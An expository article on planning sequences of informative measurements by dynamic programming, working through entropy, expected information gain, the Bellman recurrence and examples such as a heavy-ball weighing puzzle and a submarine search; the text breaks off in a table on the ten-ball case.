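# Planning a sequence of measurements by dynamic programming to gain the most information

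## The problem, and how information is counted

Sequential experimental design is the part of statistics that deals with taking measurements one after another, when each outcome can guide the choice of the next. A doctor who orders a second blood test after reading the first does this informally, as does a geologist who decides where to drill next after examining the first core. Both can take only a limited number of measurements and have to choose which ones. Dynamic programming, a general method for problems made up of successive decisions, finds the best plan by working backward from the last measurement to the first. It requires a score for what each measurement achieves, and the usual score in this field is information, which statisticians often count in bits.

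### The heavy-ball problem

A puzzle with a two-pan balance illustrates most features of the problem. An experimenter has n balls that look alike. One is heavier than the others, which all weigh the same, and the experimenter must find it in as few weighings as possible. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (Loxley and Cheung, 2021) uses this puzzle as its first worked example. The puzzle is simplified from a textbook version in which the odd ball may be heavier or lighter. In that version, nine balls allow eighteen possible answers instead of nine.

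The *unknown*, written X, is the label of the heavy ball. A *measurement* is one weighing, and we choose it by deciding which balls go on which pan. Its *outcome*, written M, is one of three readings: left pan heavier, right pan heavier, or balanced. Both pans should carry the same number of balls, since otherwise the fuller pan will normally sink wherever the heavy ball is. The *horizon* is the number of weighings still allowed.

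Before the first weighing, the experimenter has no reason to suspect one ball more than another, so each ball has probability 1/n of being the heavy one. These starting probabilities are the *prior*. After the weighing, Bayes' rule turns them into the *posterior*, the probabilities given the outcome. With an accurate balance, this means ruling out balls. If the left pan sinks, the heavy ball is equally likely to be any of the balls on that pan, and all the others are ruled out. If the pans balance, the heavy ball is among those still on the table. The posterior after one weighing becomes the prior for the next.

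Suppose any of x balls could still be the odd one, with equal probability, and the experimenter puts u of them on the balance, half on each side. Each pan sinks with probability u/(2x), and the pans balance with probability (x − u)/x. For nine balls weighed three against three, each of the three readings has probability 1/3.

### Entropy

Comparing one weighing with another requires a measure of uncertainty. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, supplied one in 1948. The *entropy* of an unknown whose possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂, … is

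H(X) = Σ pᵢ log₂ (1/pᵢ).

The term log₂ (1/p) is the information content of an answer that had probability p, which is 1 bit if p was 1/2 and 3 bits if p was 1/8. Entropy is the average of this quantity over the possible answers, so it is high when the experimenter expects to be surprised and zero when one answer is certain. If n answers are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ n, which is 3 bits for eight balls and 3.170 bits for nine.

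An uneven prior has lower entropy than a uniform one. Suppose the experimenter has handled the nine balls and now gives ball 1 a probability of 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 equally among the other eight. Nine answers are still possible, but the entropy is only 0.769 bits.

Other formulas would also rise and fall with uncertainty. Shannon held that the real justification for this one lay in its consequences, but he made it more plausible by proving that, apart from the choice of unit, only this formula meets three requirements. The measure must change continuously with the probabilities. It must grow with the number of equally likely answers. And when someone breaks a choice into stages, the entropy of the original choice must equal the sum of the stages' entropies, each weighted by the probability of reaching that stage. The requirement about stages matters most here, because a sequence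 of measurements breaks one large question into smaller ones.

### What one weighing is worth

Shannon was writing about communication. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, carried the idea over to statistics and used it to compare experiments. The problems Lindley had in mind were those where the object is "to gain knowledge about the world" and no particular decision hangs on the result. In the modern statement by Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, the information gain from an outcome is the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior. Nobody knows the outcome beforehand, so the experimenter averages over the outcomes that might occur. The result is the *expected information gain*, also called the mutual information of X and M:

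I(X;M) = H(X) − H(X|M), where H(X|M) = Σ p(m) H(X|M = m).

H(X|M) is the entropy that will remain, on average, after the measurement. For nine balls and an accurate balance there are four sensible first weighings:

| Balls on each pan | Chance of left, right, balanced | Entropy left on average (bits) | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/9, 1/9, 7/9 | 2.183 | 0.986 |
| 2 | 2/9, 2/9, 5/9 | 1.734 | 1.436 |
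| 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| 4 | 4/9, 4/9, 1/9 | 1.778 | 1.392 |

Weighing three against three always leaves three balls that could be the heavy one, so the remaining entropy is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits and the gain is 3.170 − 1.585 = 1.585 bits. The gain from weighing four against four depends on the result. One time in nine the pans balance, so the ball left on the table must be the heavy one, and the experimenter gains all 3.170 bits. The other eight times one pan sinks and leaves four candidates, a gain of only 1.170 bits. The average gain is (1/9 × 3.170) + (8/9 × 1.170) = 1.392 bits.

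The expected gain of a measurement is never negative, but a particular outcome can increase the entropy. Suppose the experimenter who is 90% sure of ball 1 first weighs it against ball 2. About 9% of the time the pans balance, which clears both balls and leaves the other seven equally suspect. The entropy then rises from 0.769 bits to 2.807, so the experimenter is more uncertain, though no longer wrongly confident in ball 1. The expected gain of the weighing is still 0.523 bits.

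Some authors leave the prior entropy, H(X), out of the score. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, which follows Lindley's proposal, defines the value of an experiment as the negative entropy of the final posterior. Leaving out H(X) doesn't change which weighing is chosen. H(X) is the same whichever weighing comes next, so the weighing with the largest expected gain also leaves the least entropy on average.

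### When the outcome's own entropy is enough

Working out a posterior for every possible outcome is easy with nine balls and laborious in larger problems. A shortcut comes from looking at the unknown and the outcome together. Their joint entropy H(X,M) is the same whether one learns the outcome first and then the answer, or the answer first and then the outcome:

H(X,M) = H(M) + H(X|M) = H(X) + H(M|X).

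Rearranging the two right-hand expressions gives

I(X;M) = H(X) − H(X|M) = H(M) − H(M|X).

H(M|X) is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain for someone who already knew the answer. With an accurate balance, anyone who knows which ball is heavy and where it sits can predict the reading, so H(M|X) = 0 and the expected gain is the entropy of the outcome. For four against four, that is (8/9 × log₂ 9/4) + (1/9 × log₂ 9) = 1.392 bits, which matches the figure in the table and can be calculated without the posteriors.

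Loxley and Cheung build their whole method on this noiseless case, which lets them look for the measurements whose outcomes are hardest to predict. A balance has three possible outcomes, and entropy is largest when all three are equally likely, so a single weighing can yield at most log₂ 3 bits.

The shortcut fails when the instrument makes errors. Suppose the balance shows the true reading nine times in ten and otherwise shows one of the two wrong readings at random. Weighing three balls against three still produces three equally likely readings, so H(M) is still 1.585 bits. But someone who knew which ball was heavy would now be unsure of the reading, with H(M|X) = 0.569 bits, so the expected gain drops to 1.016 bits. A balance that gave entirely random readings would also have an outcome entropy of 1.585 bits, but its expected gain would be zero. An experimenter who went by outcome entropy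 alone could therefore prefer the least informative instrument.

These figures depend on the prior, as Lindley's measure does in general. But Lindley also used the measure to compare some pairs of experiments without reference to any prior. For example, a weighing on an accurate balance is at least as informative as one on a faulty copy of it, whatever the experimenter believed beforehand.

Even with a perfect instrument, H(M|X) can be positive, depending on which unknown the experimenter chooses. Rainforth and colleagues point out that the unknown can be almost any quantity of interest, including a prediction about future data, and need not describe the system completely. Suppose the experimenter only wants to know whether the heavy ball is one of balls 1 to 3, and weighs balls 4 to 6 against balls 7 to 9 on a perfectly accurate balance. The outcome entropy is again 1.585 bits. But if the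 heavy ball is not one of balls 1 to 3, the left and right pans are equally likely to sink, and which one sinks is irrelevant to the question. This contributes 2/3 of a bit to H(M|X), leaving an expected gain of 0.918 bits. That is the full entropy of the question, so the weighing settles it, but the outcome entropy overstates the gain by more than half. The noiseless formula holds only when the unknown, as the experimenter has defined it, fixes the outcome exactly.

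### Adding up several measurements

For a sequence of N measurements the *chain rule* gives the total:

I(X; M₁, …, M_N) = I(X;M₁) + I(X;M₂|M₁) + … + I(X;M_N|M₁, …, M_{N−1}).

Each term is the expected gain from one measurement, calculated from the posterior given the earlier outcomes and then averaged over the possible values of those outcomes. The sum is the expected fall in entropy from the prior to the final posterior. Rainforth and colleagues state the rule for the case considered here, in which the experimenter chooses each measurement after seeing the earlier outcomes.

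In the nine-ball problem, weighing four against four first yields 1.392 bits. With probability 8/9 four suspects remain, and weighing one of them against another has outcome probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which yields 1.5 bits. With probability 1/9 the first weighing has already identified the ball, and a second adds nothing. The second weighing therefore yields 8/9 × 1.5 = 1.333 bits on average, and the pair yields 2.725. Counting the remaining uncertainty directly gives the same result, since two suspects remain with probability 4/9, leaving an average of 0.444 of the original 3.170 bits still to be gained. Weighing three against three, then one against one among the three remaining suspects, yields all 3.170 bits, 1.585 from each weighing.

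The conditions in the later terms ("given M₁", and so on) are essential. If the same six balls are weighed in the same way twice on an accurate balance, the second reading has an entropy of 1.585 bits when considered alone. But it adds no information, because anyone who has seen the first reading can predict it. On the faulty balance, a repeat has some value as a check on the first reading. If the errors are independent, the second reading adds 0.307 bits to the first one's 1.016. Doubling the first figure would count much of the same information twice.

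Rainforth and colleagues also note that the sum is correct only if the experimenter updates beliefs about everything uncertain in the model, including quantities of no interest in themselves. For example, an experimenter who does not know how often the balance errs has to revise that estimate along with the probabilities of the balls. Two contradictory readings of the same weighing are also evidence about the balance, and ignoring that evidence would distort the value placed on every later weighing.

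The chain rule turns the value of a whole sequence into a sum with one term for each stage, the form dynamic programming needs. But the terms are not independent, because the first weighing determines which suspects remain and therefore what the second can achieve. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) gives this as a reason to maximise the total gain rather than the gain at each step, since the total includes the later effects of an early choice.

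### Three ways to choose

Experimenters can plan the whole sequence by dynamic programming, take the most informative next measurement each time, as Lindley proposed, or fix the schedule before seeing any outcome. Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues (2026) report in *TestBED*, a software toolkit and benchmark for comparing design methods, that expected information gain over the whole sequence remains the most common objective. Yet they found a well-tuned fixed schedule surprisingly strong on several popular test problems, so planning by dynamic programming needs justification. The case for it depends on whether information is the right thing to maximise, how much of the past the planner must remember, how quickly the computation grows with the number of choices, and how much better the resulting measurements are.

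## Planning the whole sequence by backward induction

A measurement provides information immediately, but it also affects which measurements can follow and how much information they can provide. An experimenter who considers only the immediate gain may be left with only poor measurements. This is Loxley and Cheung's main argument for planning. In some problems, the best sequence starts with a modest gain because that start allows the experimenter to gain more later. The greedy rule, which always chooses the most informative next measurement, never accepts a smaller immediate gain for a larger total.

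Huan and Marzouk (2017), in *Sequential Optimal Experimental Design via Stochastic Control*, give an example with only two measurements. An experimenter has to locate the source of a contaminant plume on a line with a movable sensor. The sensor starts well to the right of where the source probably lies, and moving it carries a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. After the first measurement, a strong wind will blow the plume to the right. The greedy rule ignores this wind and has an expected reward (information minus movement penalties) of 0.07. A plan that allows for the wind has an expected reward of 0.15.

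### From factory inspection to Bellman

Statisticians first learned to plan in stages through industrial inspection. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, recalls that statistical theory had until recently dealt only with samples whose size and composition the experimenter fixed in advance. In double sampling, an early exception, an inspector draws a sample from a lot, accepts the lot if few items are defective, rejects it if many are, and draws a second sample only if the number falls in between. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald and others extended this idea into *sequential analysis*, in which the inspector tests items one at a time and can stop after any of them.

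Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, treated a more general problem. At each stage the decision-maker can either stop and act or take another observation. Each observation adds to the total loss, as does a wrong action. The decision-maker therefore compares the expected loss from acting now with the expected total loss from continuing. The loss from continuing depends on how well the decision-maker will choose at later stages, so those choices have to be worked out first. Robbins credits Wald's 1950 book with stating the problem of sequential design in full generality and outlining an inductive method for solving it. Nobody yet had explicit recipes for problems of practical interest.

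Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, turned this way of reasoning into a general theory in the early 1950s. Klein (2007), in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing*, names two earlier studies that used the same kind of recursion. In 1944 Pierre Massé, a French engineer, asked how much water to release each month from hydroelectric reservoirs when future rainfall was uncertain. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow, Ted Harris and Jacob Marschak studied how the US Navy should restock spare parts. In both problems, the right decision now depends on what the remaining stock will be worth later if managed well.

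In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) noted that with more than a few stages and a few choices at each, there are too many possible sequences of decisions to list and compare. He argued that it is enough to have a rule that gives the right decision for the system's current state. To find such a rule, he used the *principle of optimality*, which states that whatever the first decision was, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the state it led to. If a plan continued badly from some state it might reach, a better continuation from that state would improve the whole plan, so the original plan could not have been optimal.

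Bellman's bibliography begins with the 1949 paper by Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, and in 1956 he brought the method back to sequential experiments. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) describes Bellman's problem, in which an experimenter has two machines, knows how often one of them succeeds, and can learn about the other only by trying it. Bellman proposed using backward recursion to maximize the number of successes, with later successes counting for less. Information therefore mattered only as a means to more successes.

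Other researchers made reducing uncertainty the goal itself. In *Sequential DOE via dynamic programming* ("DOE" stands for design of experiments), Ben-Gal and Caramanis (2002) trace this use of dynamic programming to a paper Bradt and Karlin published in 1956, the same year as Lindley's.

### The recurrence

Loxley and Cheung apply Bellman's method with information, measured in bits, as the reward. An experimenter with an accurate instrument can take N measurements, numbered from k = 0 to k = N − 1, and wants the most information in total. Someone who already knew the answer could predict the first outcome, work out which measurement the policy selects next, predict that outcome too, and so on to the end. The information from the sequence therefore equals the joint entropy of its outcomes, just as the information from a single measurement equals the entropy of its outcome.

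That entropy is the average of log₂ 1/p(m_0, …, m_{N−1}). The probability of a series is the probability of the first outcome, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

log₂ 1/p(m_0, …, m_{N−1}) = log₂ 1/p(m_0) + log₂ 1/p(m_1|m_0) + … + log₂ 1/p(m_{N−1}|m_0, …, m_{N−2}).

Each outcome adds its own information content to the total, and the experimenter wants the policy with the largest average total. With one measurement left, only one term remains, and the best choice is the measurement whose outcome has the most entropy. With two left, each choice earns its own term and then leads to a situation with one measurement left, whose best value the experimenter already knows. The same step works for three, four or any larger number, and it gives the *Bellman recurrence*:

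J_k(x) = max over u in U_k(x) of E[ log₂ 1/p(m|x,u) + J_{k+1}(f(x,u,m)) ].

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the *state*, meaning whatever the experimenter must remember from the past to choose well from now on. In the heavy-ball problem it is the number of balls that could still be the heavy one.
- u is the next measurement, and U_k(x) is the set of measurements that are feasible in state x at stage k.
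- m is the outcome, and p(m|x,u) is its probability when the experimenter takes measurement u in state x.
- f(x,u,m) is the state that follows. If four of nine balls sit on each pan and the left pan sinks, the new state is 4.
- E is the average over the possible outcomes m, weighted by their probabilities.
- J_k(x) is the *value function*, the most information that the experimenter can expect from measurement k and all later ones, starting in state x.

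The first term inside the brackets is the information gained now, and the second is the value of the experimenter's position after the measurement. Huan and Marzouk's slides present the greedy rule as this kind of equation with the second term crossed out.

The recurrence also needs a starting point, called the *terminal condition*. After the last measurement no more information can be gained, so J_N(x) = 0 for every x. Loxley and Cheung allow for a final reward that depends on the last state, but set it to zero in their worked examples. The algorithm has three steps.

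1. Set J_N(x) = 0 for every state in which the sequence could end.
2. Go to stage N − 1. For every possible state, calculate the bracketed average for each feasible measurement. Record the largest average as J_{N−1}(x), and record the measurement that achieves it as μ_{N−1}(x).
3. Repeat step 2 for stage N − 2, using the values just found, and carry on back to stage 0.

This procedure is *backward induction*. It produces J_0(x_0), the most information that N measurements can be expected to yield from the actual starting state, and a policy in the form of a table. The experimenter works forward through the table: they look up μ_0(x_0), take that measurement, see which state the outcome leads to, and look up the next measurement for that state. If two measurements tie for the largest average, both are optimal.

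In Loxley and Cheung's version, the set U_k(x) depends on the state, so the current choice and its outcome determine which measurements will be available next. They regard this feature as distinctive. They also extend the recurrence to a ship or robot that has to travel between measurements. Its position becomes part of the state, and the maximisation covers its moves as well as its measurements. If the vehicle may drift off course, the recurrence averages over where it might end up.

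### Why the recurrence finds the best policy

Loxley and Cheung refer to a textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas for the proof, which uses induction starting at the last stage. The proof shows that, for every stage k and state x, no policy can gain more than J_k(x) on average from that point on, and that the policy in the table gains exactly this much.

At stage N no measurements remain, so every policy gains zero and the statement is true. Now suppose that it is true for stage k + 1, and take any policy at all, including one that makes use of the full record of earlier outcomes. In state x at stage k, the policy calls for some measurement u. If the outcome is m, the experimenter gains log₂ 1/p(m|x,u) bits and arrives in state f(x,u,m). From there, by the supposition, the policy can gain no more than J_{k+1}(f(x,u,m)) on average. Its expected total is therefore at most

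E[ log₂ 1/p(m|x,u) + J_{k+1}(f(x,u,m)) ].

This quantity can't exceed J_k(x), because J_k(x) is its maximum over all feasible u, so no policy gains more than J_k(x). The measurement listed in the table attains this maximum, and by the same supposition, following the table from the next state onward gains the full J_{k+1}. Following the table from stage k therefore gains exactly J_k(x), so the statement is also true at stage k. Repeating this step proves it for every earlier stage, back to stage 0.

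The proof relies on two properties of the problem. The gains from separate stages must add up to the total, which the logarithm guarantees. And the state must contain everything in the past that affects the future, since otherwise J_{k+1} would not be a function of the state alone. (A best measurement also has to exist in each state, as it always does when the experimenter chooses from a finite list.)

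Loxley and Cheung make the stronger assumption that the outcomes are independent random variables, so each term in their sum is the entropy of one outcome without conditioning on earlier ones. Their own examples do not meet this condition. For instance, after a first weighing of four balls against four, the probabilities of the second weighing's outcomes depend on whether the pans balanced.

The method works all the same, because the chain rule never required independence. It requires the probability of each outcome *given the past*, and the recurrence has the right probability whenever

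p(m_k | all earlier measurements and outcomes, u_k) = p(m_k | x_k, u_k).

In words, once the experimenter knows the state, the rest of the history doesn't help predict the next outcome. The number of suspects meets this condition in the heavy-ball problem. If four balls are under suspicion, the chances for the next weighing are the same whether the left pan sank or the right one did. When a proposed state doesn't meet the condition, Loxley and Cheung recommend adding the missing information to it, though this creates more states to evaluate.

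### The search for a submarine

Planning makes little difference in the heavy-ball problem. In Loxley and Cheung's second example, which is adapted from a familiar guessing game and small enough to solve by hand, a greedy strategy does clearly worse than a planned one.

A submarine lies still in one of the nine squares of a 3 by 3 grid, and each square is equally likely. A ship looks for it with sonar. Each search covers the ship's own square and any adjacent squares above, below, left and right of it. If the submarine is in any of these, the crew learns exactly where it is. The ship may start anywhere, and each move then takes it two squares along a row or column, or one square diagonally. The squares are numbered from 1 to 9, row by row from the top left.

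The sonar covers five squares from the centre (square 5), four from the middle of an edge (such as square 4), and three from a corner. A search from the centre finds the submarine with probability 5/9, which yields log₂ 9 bits, and otherwise leaves four possible squares, which yields log₂(9/4) bits. Its expected gain is (5/9 × 3.170) + (4/9 × 1.170) = 2.281 bits. The same calculation gives 1.880 bits for an edge and 1.447 for a corner, so under the greedy rule the ship goes to the centre.

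To see what happens next, let s be the number of squares not yet searched and let u be the number of new squares that a search covers. The recurrence simplifies to

J = log₂ s − ((s − u)/s) × (log₂ (s − u) − J_next).

Here J_next is the value of the ship's next position if the search finds nothing. The last bracket is the uncertainty that would remain after an unsuccessful search, minus the part that later searches are expected to remove. A perfect plan makes this bracket zero.

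Suppose the ship has three searches. Backward induction begins with the last one.

Suppose one search is left. If the ship started at square 4 and then crossed to square 6, only squares 2 and 8 remain. It can reach either, and searching one also resolves the other, so the value is 1 bit. If the ship started in the centre and then went to a corner, three corners remain and a search covers only one of them, so the value is 1.585 − (2/3 × 1) = 0.918 bits.

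After a first search from square 4, the ship has two searches left, and squares 2, 3, 6, 8 and 9 remain. Crossing to square 6 covers three of them, and the value is 2.322 − (2/5 × (1 − 1)) = 2.322 bits, which is all the remaining uncertainty. After a first search from the centre, the four corners remain, and the ship can cover only one of them per search. The value is 2 − (3/4 × (1.585 − 0.918)) = 1.5 of the 2 bits remaining.

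With three searches left, starting at the edge is worth 3.170 − (5/9 × (2.322 − 2.322)) = 3.170 bits. Starting at the centre is worth 3.170 − (4/9 × (2 − 1.5)) = 2.948 bits.

The edge start therefore guarantees that the crew will locate the submarine within three searches. The centre start may need four. The same method gives the best total for every starting square and every number of searches, in bits:

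| Searches allowed | Start at centre | Start at edge | Start at corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.281 | 1.880 | 1.447 |
| 2 | 2.642 | 2.948 | 2.642 |
| 3 | 2.948 | 3.170 | 2.948 |
| 4 | 3.170 | 3.170 | 3.170 |

Starting at the edge gains 0.401 bits less than starting at the centre on the first search, but 0.306 bits more in total after two searches. It also takes fewer searches to locate the submarine, 1.78 on average compared with 2 for the centre start.

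The centre is a poor place to begin because of how the ship moves. If the grid were coloured like a chessboard, with the centre and corners black, every permitted move would keep the ship on its colour. A ship that starts in the centre can therefore only visit corners, and each corner search adds a single new square. A ship that starts in the middle of an edge can reach the middle of every other edge, where the sonar covers more than at a corner.

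In the usual form of the game, the ship can move to any square, and the greedy rule loses nothing. From the centre the ship would go to square 2, where its sonar covers both upper corners, and its third search would distinguish between the lower corners. The totals after each search would be 2.281, 2.948 and 3.170 bits, and no plan could improve on any of them. So the greedy rule's loss in this example comes entirely from the restriction on movement. Loxley and Cheung chose the restriction to make the ship more realistic, and many real instruments do have to travel. But this example gives no reason to plan when every measurement remains available at every stage.

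Solving the recurrence also reveals ties that are easy to miss. Loxley and Cheung list only the plans in which the ship crosses to the opposite edge on its second search. The ship can do equally well over three searches by going from square 4 to square 2, which covers two new squares, and then to square 8, which covers two of the remaining three and leaves the last to be inferred by elimination. This route gains only 2.642 bits in the first two searches, compared with 2.948 for crossing, but both gain 3.170 bits in three. Crossing is therefore better if the crew might have to stop after two.

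### Fixing the number of measurements, or the information required

Loxley and Cheung describe two ways to use the algorithm. In the first, the experimenter knows how many measurements the budget allows, sets N to that number, and reads off the policy and its value J_0. The number has to be right because the best plan for a short horizon need not be the start of the best plan for a longer one. In the submarine table, the best first search is at the centre if there is only one search, but at an edge if there are two or three.

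In the second, the experimenter knows how much information the task requires and wants the smallest N that will supply it. They run the recurrence for one measurement, then two, then three, and stop as soon as J_0 reaches the required amount. No smaller N is enough, because J_0 is the most that any policy could gain, and it was too low for every smaller N. For the submarine, the best totals for one, two and three measurements are 2.281, 2.948 and 3.170 bits. Locating it for certain takes log₂ 9 = 3.170 bits, so N = 3. When the rules of the problem are the same at every stage, each extra measurement requires only one more backward step, because the values for the shorter horizons still hold.

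The second use guarantees a result only when the target is the whole of the initial entropy, because J_0 is an average. If the average uncertainty left over is zero, it must be zero for every series of outcomes, since entropy can't be negative. With a lower target, some series of outcomes can fall short. For example, two searches are enough to meet a target of 2.9 bits on average, but two times in nine they would leave two squares where the submarine could be, which is one bit of uncertainty.

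According to Ben-Gal and Caramanis, DeGroot distinguished two similar goals in 1962. One is to minimize the expected uncertainty after a fixed number of experiments, which matches the first use of the algorithm. The other is to reach a fixed level of uncertainty with the fewest experiments *on average*. Loxley and Cheung's second use of the algorithm finds the smallest number of experiments to schedule in advance, which can favour a different plan. In the submarine search, the two routes from square 4 both need at most three searches, but the crossing needs 1.78 on average and the route through square 2 needs 1.89.

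### When measurements contain errors

The reward log₂ 1/p(m|x,u) counts all the surprise in an outcome, so it overstates the information from a faulty instrument. Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, state the recurrence in a form that covers errors too:

J_k(x) = max over u of E[ g_k(x,u,m) + J_{k+1}(f(x,u,m)) ], with J_N(x) = g_N(x).

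The function g_k is any reward or cost that comes with measurement k, such as its price, and g_N is a reward that depends on where the sequence ends. The state must now include the posterior, because a noisy outcome changes the probabilities of the possible answers rather than simply ruling some of them out.

Huan and Marzouk count all the information in the final reward, which measures how far the final posterior has moved from the original prior, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If an answer had probability pᵢ at the start and has probability qᵢ at the end, the divergence is Σ qᵢ log₂ (qᵢ/pᵢ) in bits. Its average over all possible outcomes is the expected information gain of the whole sequence. In Bellman's equation of 1954, the entire return also depended on the final state.

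The chain rule allows the planner to count the same total one measurement at a time:

J_k(x) = max over u of { I(X;M|x,u) + E[ J_{k+1}(f(x,u,m)) ] }, with J_N(x) = 0.

The term I(X;M|x,u) is the expected information gain of measurement u, calculated from the posterior in state x. With an accurate instrument, it reduces to the entropy of the outcome, and the recurrence becomes Loxley and Cheung's. The same proof by induction works in the general case because it assumes only that the reward adds up over the stages and depends only on the state, the measurement and the outcome.

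A planner can therefore score individual outcomes in different ways and still arrive at the same plan. Take again the experimenter who is 90% sure of ball 1 and weighs it against ball 2 on an accurate balance:

| Outcome | Probability | Fall in entropy (bits) | Divergence from prior (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball 1 sinks | 0.9 | 0.769 | 0.152 |
| Ball 2 sinks | 0.0125 | 0.769 | 6.322 |
| Pans balance | 0.0875 | −2.038 | 3.515 |
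| Average | | 0.523 | 0.523 |

The two scores differ for every outcome. When the pans balance, the first score is negative, but the divergence is large and positive because the outcome has overturned a confident belief. Their averages are equal, though, as they are for any measurement, and the recurrence uses only averages. The divergences in the last column also equal log₂ 1/p(m), the reward in Loxley and Cheung's version. This holds whenever the instrument is accurate and each outcome only rules out some of the answers.

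Costs become more important when the unknown is a continuous quantity and the measurements are noisy, because the information to be gained then has no upper limit. Ben-Gal and Caramanis work this out for linear regression, where the experimenter estimates p coefficients from readings with normally distributed errors. If the experimenter keeps repeating a well-balanced set of experiments, the kth repetition adds (p/2) log₂ (k/(k − 1)) bits. The second adds p/2 bits and the tenth about 0.076p. Every repetition adds some information, but at some point another one costs more than its information is worth. They therefore include the cost of experiments in the recurrence, which then determines when to stop as well as what to measure.

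## The heavy-ball problem solved by backward induction

If the balance is accurate and weighing is free, the recurrence has no noise or cost terms, so an experimenter can solve the heavy-ball problem by hand. The solution includes cases where several plans are equally good, and one where there are too few weighings to guarantee finding the ball.

### The recurrence for a balance

As before, x is the number of candidate balls, meaning those that could still be the heavy one, and u is the number of them on the balance, half on each pan. So u can be any even number from 2 up to x. Balls that earlier weighings have cleared stay off the pans. Each reading determines how many candidates are left:

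| Reading | Probability | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Left pan sinks | u/(2x) | u/2 |
| Right pan sinks | u/(2x) | u/2 |
| Pans balance | (x − u)/x | x − u |

Loxley and Cheung put these entries into the Bellman recurrence and obtain

J_k(x) = max over u of { (u/x) [log₂ (2x/u) + J_{k+1}(u/2)] + ((x − u)/x) [log₂ (x/(x − u)) + J_{k+1}(x − u)] }.

The first square bracket covers both readings in which a pan sinks, since they have the same probability and leave the same number of candidates. If every candidate is on the balance, u = x and the second part drops out. The terminal condition is J_N(x) = 0, as usual, and J_k(1) = 0 at every stage because a lone candidate must be the heavy ball.

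A small rearrangement makes the recurrence easier to use by hand. Let R_k(x) = log₂ x − J_k(x), which is the uncertainty that the best plan will still leave, on average, after the last weighing. The number of candidates left is always x times the probability of the reading, so substituting R_k into the recurrence cancels all the logarithms and gives

R_k(x) = min over u of { (u/x) R_{k+1}(u/2) + ((x − u)/x) R_{k+1}(x − u) }, with R_N(x) = log₂ x.

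So an experimenter who wants the most total information doesn't have to count the bits gained at each step. They only need to work out how many candidates each plan might end with, and how likely each ending is.

### Two, three and four balls

Backward induction starts with one weighing left. With two balls, the only choice is to weigh one against the other. Each pan sinks with probability 1/2, so J_{N−1}(2) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit. With three balls, the only choice is again to weigh one against another, but the three possible readings are equally likely, so J_{N−1}(3) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. In both cases the weighing removes all the uncertainty.

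Four balls are the first case with a real choice:

- One against one (u = 2) gives ½ log₂ 4 + ½ log₂ 2 = 1.5 bits.
- Two against two (u = 4) gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit, because one pan is certain to sink and the only question is which.

So J_{N−1}(4) = 1.5 bits. This is half a bit less than the experimenter needs to identify the ball, because half the time the pans balance and leave two candidates.

With two weighings left, each choice also earns the value of the position it leads to:

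- One against one: ½ (log₂ 4 + J_{N−1}(1)) + ½ (log₂ 2 + J_{N−1}(2)) = ½ (2 + 0) + ½ (1 + 1) = 2 bits.
- Two against two: log₂ 2 + J_{N−1}(2) = 1 + 1 = 2 bits.

The two plans tie, and both are certain to find the heavy ball. An experimenter who starts by weighing one ball against one finds it immediately half the time. Otherwise the pans balance, so the heavy ball is one of the two still on the table, and the second weighing compares them. An experimenter who starts with two against two always learns which pair contains the heavy ball, but always needs the second weighing to compare the two balls in that pair.

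Loxley and Cheung regard finding this tie as dynamic programming's contribution to the puzzle. A greedy experimenter compares 1.5 bits with 1 bit and finds only the first plan, while backward induction finds both. However, the greedy experimenter loses nothing by missing the second plan, and needs fewer weighings on average.

The tie arises because two weighings can produce nine different series of readings, and the experimenter has only four balls to tell apart. The second weighing can therefore make up for an inefficient first one. With only one weighing left, no later weighing can make up the loss, and one against one is better by half a bit.

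### Values for up to ten balls

The same arithmetic gives the values for larger numbers of balls. Each value for two weighings uses only the values for one. For six balls, for instance, weighing two against two always leaves two candidates, so the total is 1.585 + 1 = 2.585 bits. Weighing three against three always leaves three candidates, and the total is 1 + 1.585, which is the same. The best totals, in bits, are:

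| Candidates | Initial uncertainty | Best total, one weighing | Balls on each pan | Best total, two weighings | Balls on each pan at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1 | 1.585 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.000 | 1.500 | 1 | 2.000 | 1 or 2 |
| 5 | 2.322 | 1.522 | 2 | 2.322 | 1 or 2 |
| 6 | 2.585 | 1.585 | 2 | 2.585 | 2 or 3 |
| 7 | 2.807 | 1.557 | 2 | 2.807 | 2 or 3 |
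| 8 | 3.000 | 1.561 | 3 | 3.000 | 3 |
| 9 | 3.170 | 1.585 | 3 | 3.170 | 3 |
| 10 | 3.322 | 1.571 | 3 | 3.122 | 3 |

A single weighing yields its maximum of log₂ 3 bits only when the candidates divide exactly into thirds, so its value goes up and down as balls are added. The value of two weighings rises up to nine balls and then drops, so an experimenter expects to learn slightly less from them with ten balls than with nine, even though there is more to learn.

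### Ten balls and two weighings

The ten-ball case deserves a closer look because the experimenter can't be certain of success. There are five possible first weighings. The table shows what each one yields when the experimenter makes the best use of the second:

| Balls on each pan | First gain (bits) | Expected second gain (bits) | Total (bits) | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.922 | 1.249 | 2.171 | 1.151 |
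| 2 | 1.371 | 1.351 | 2.722 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 1.571 | 1.551 | 3.122 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 1.522 | 1.400 | 2.922 | 0.400 |
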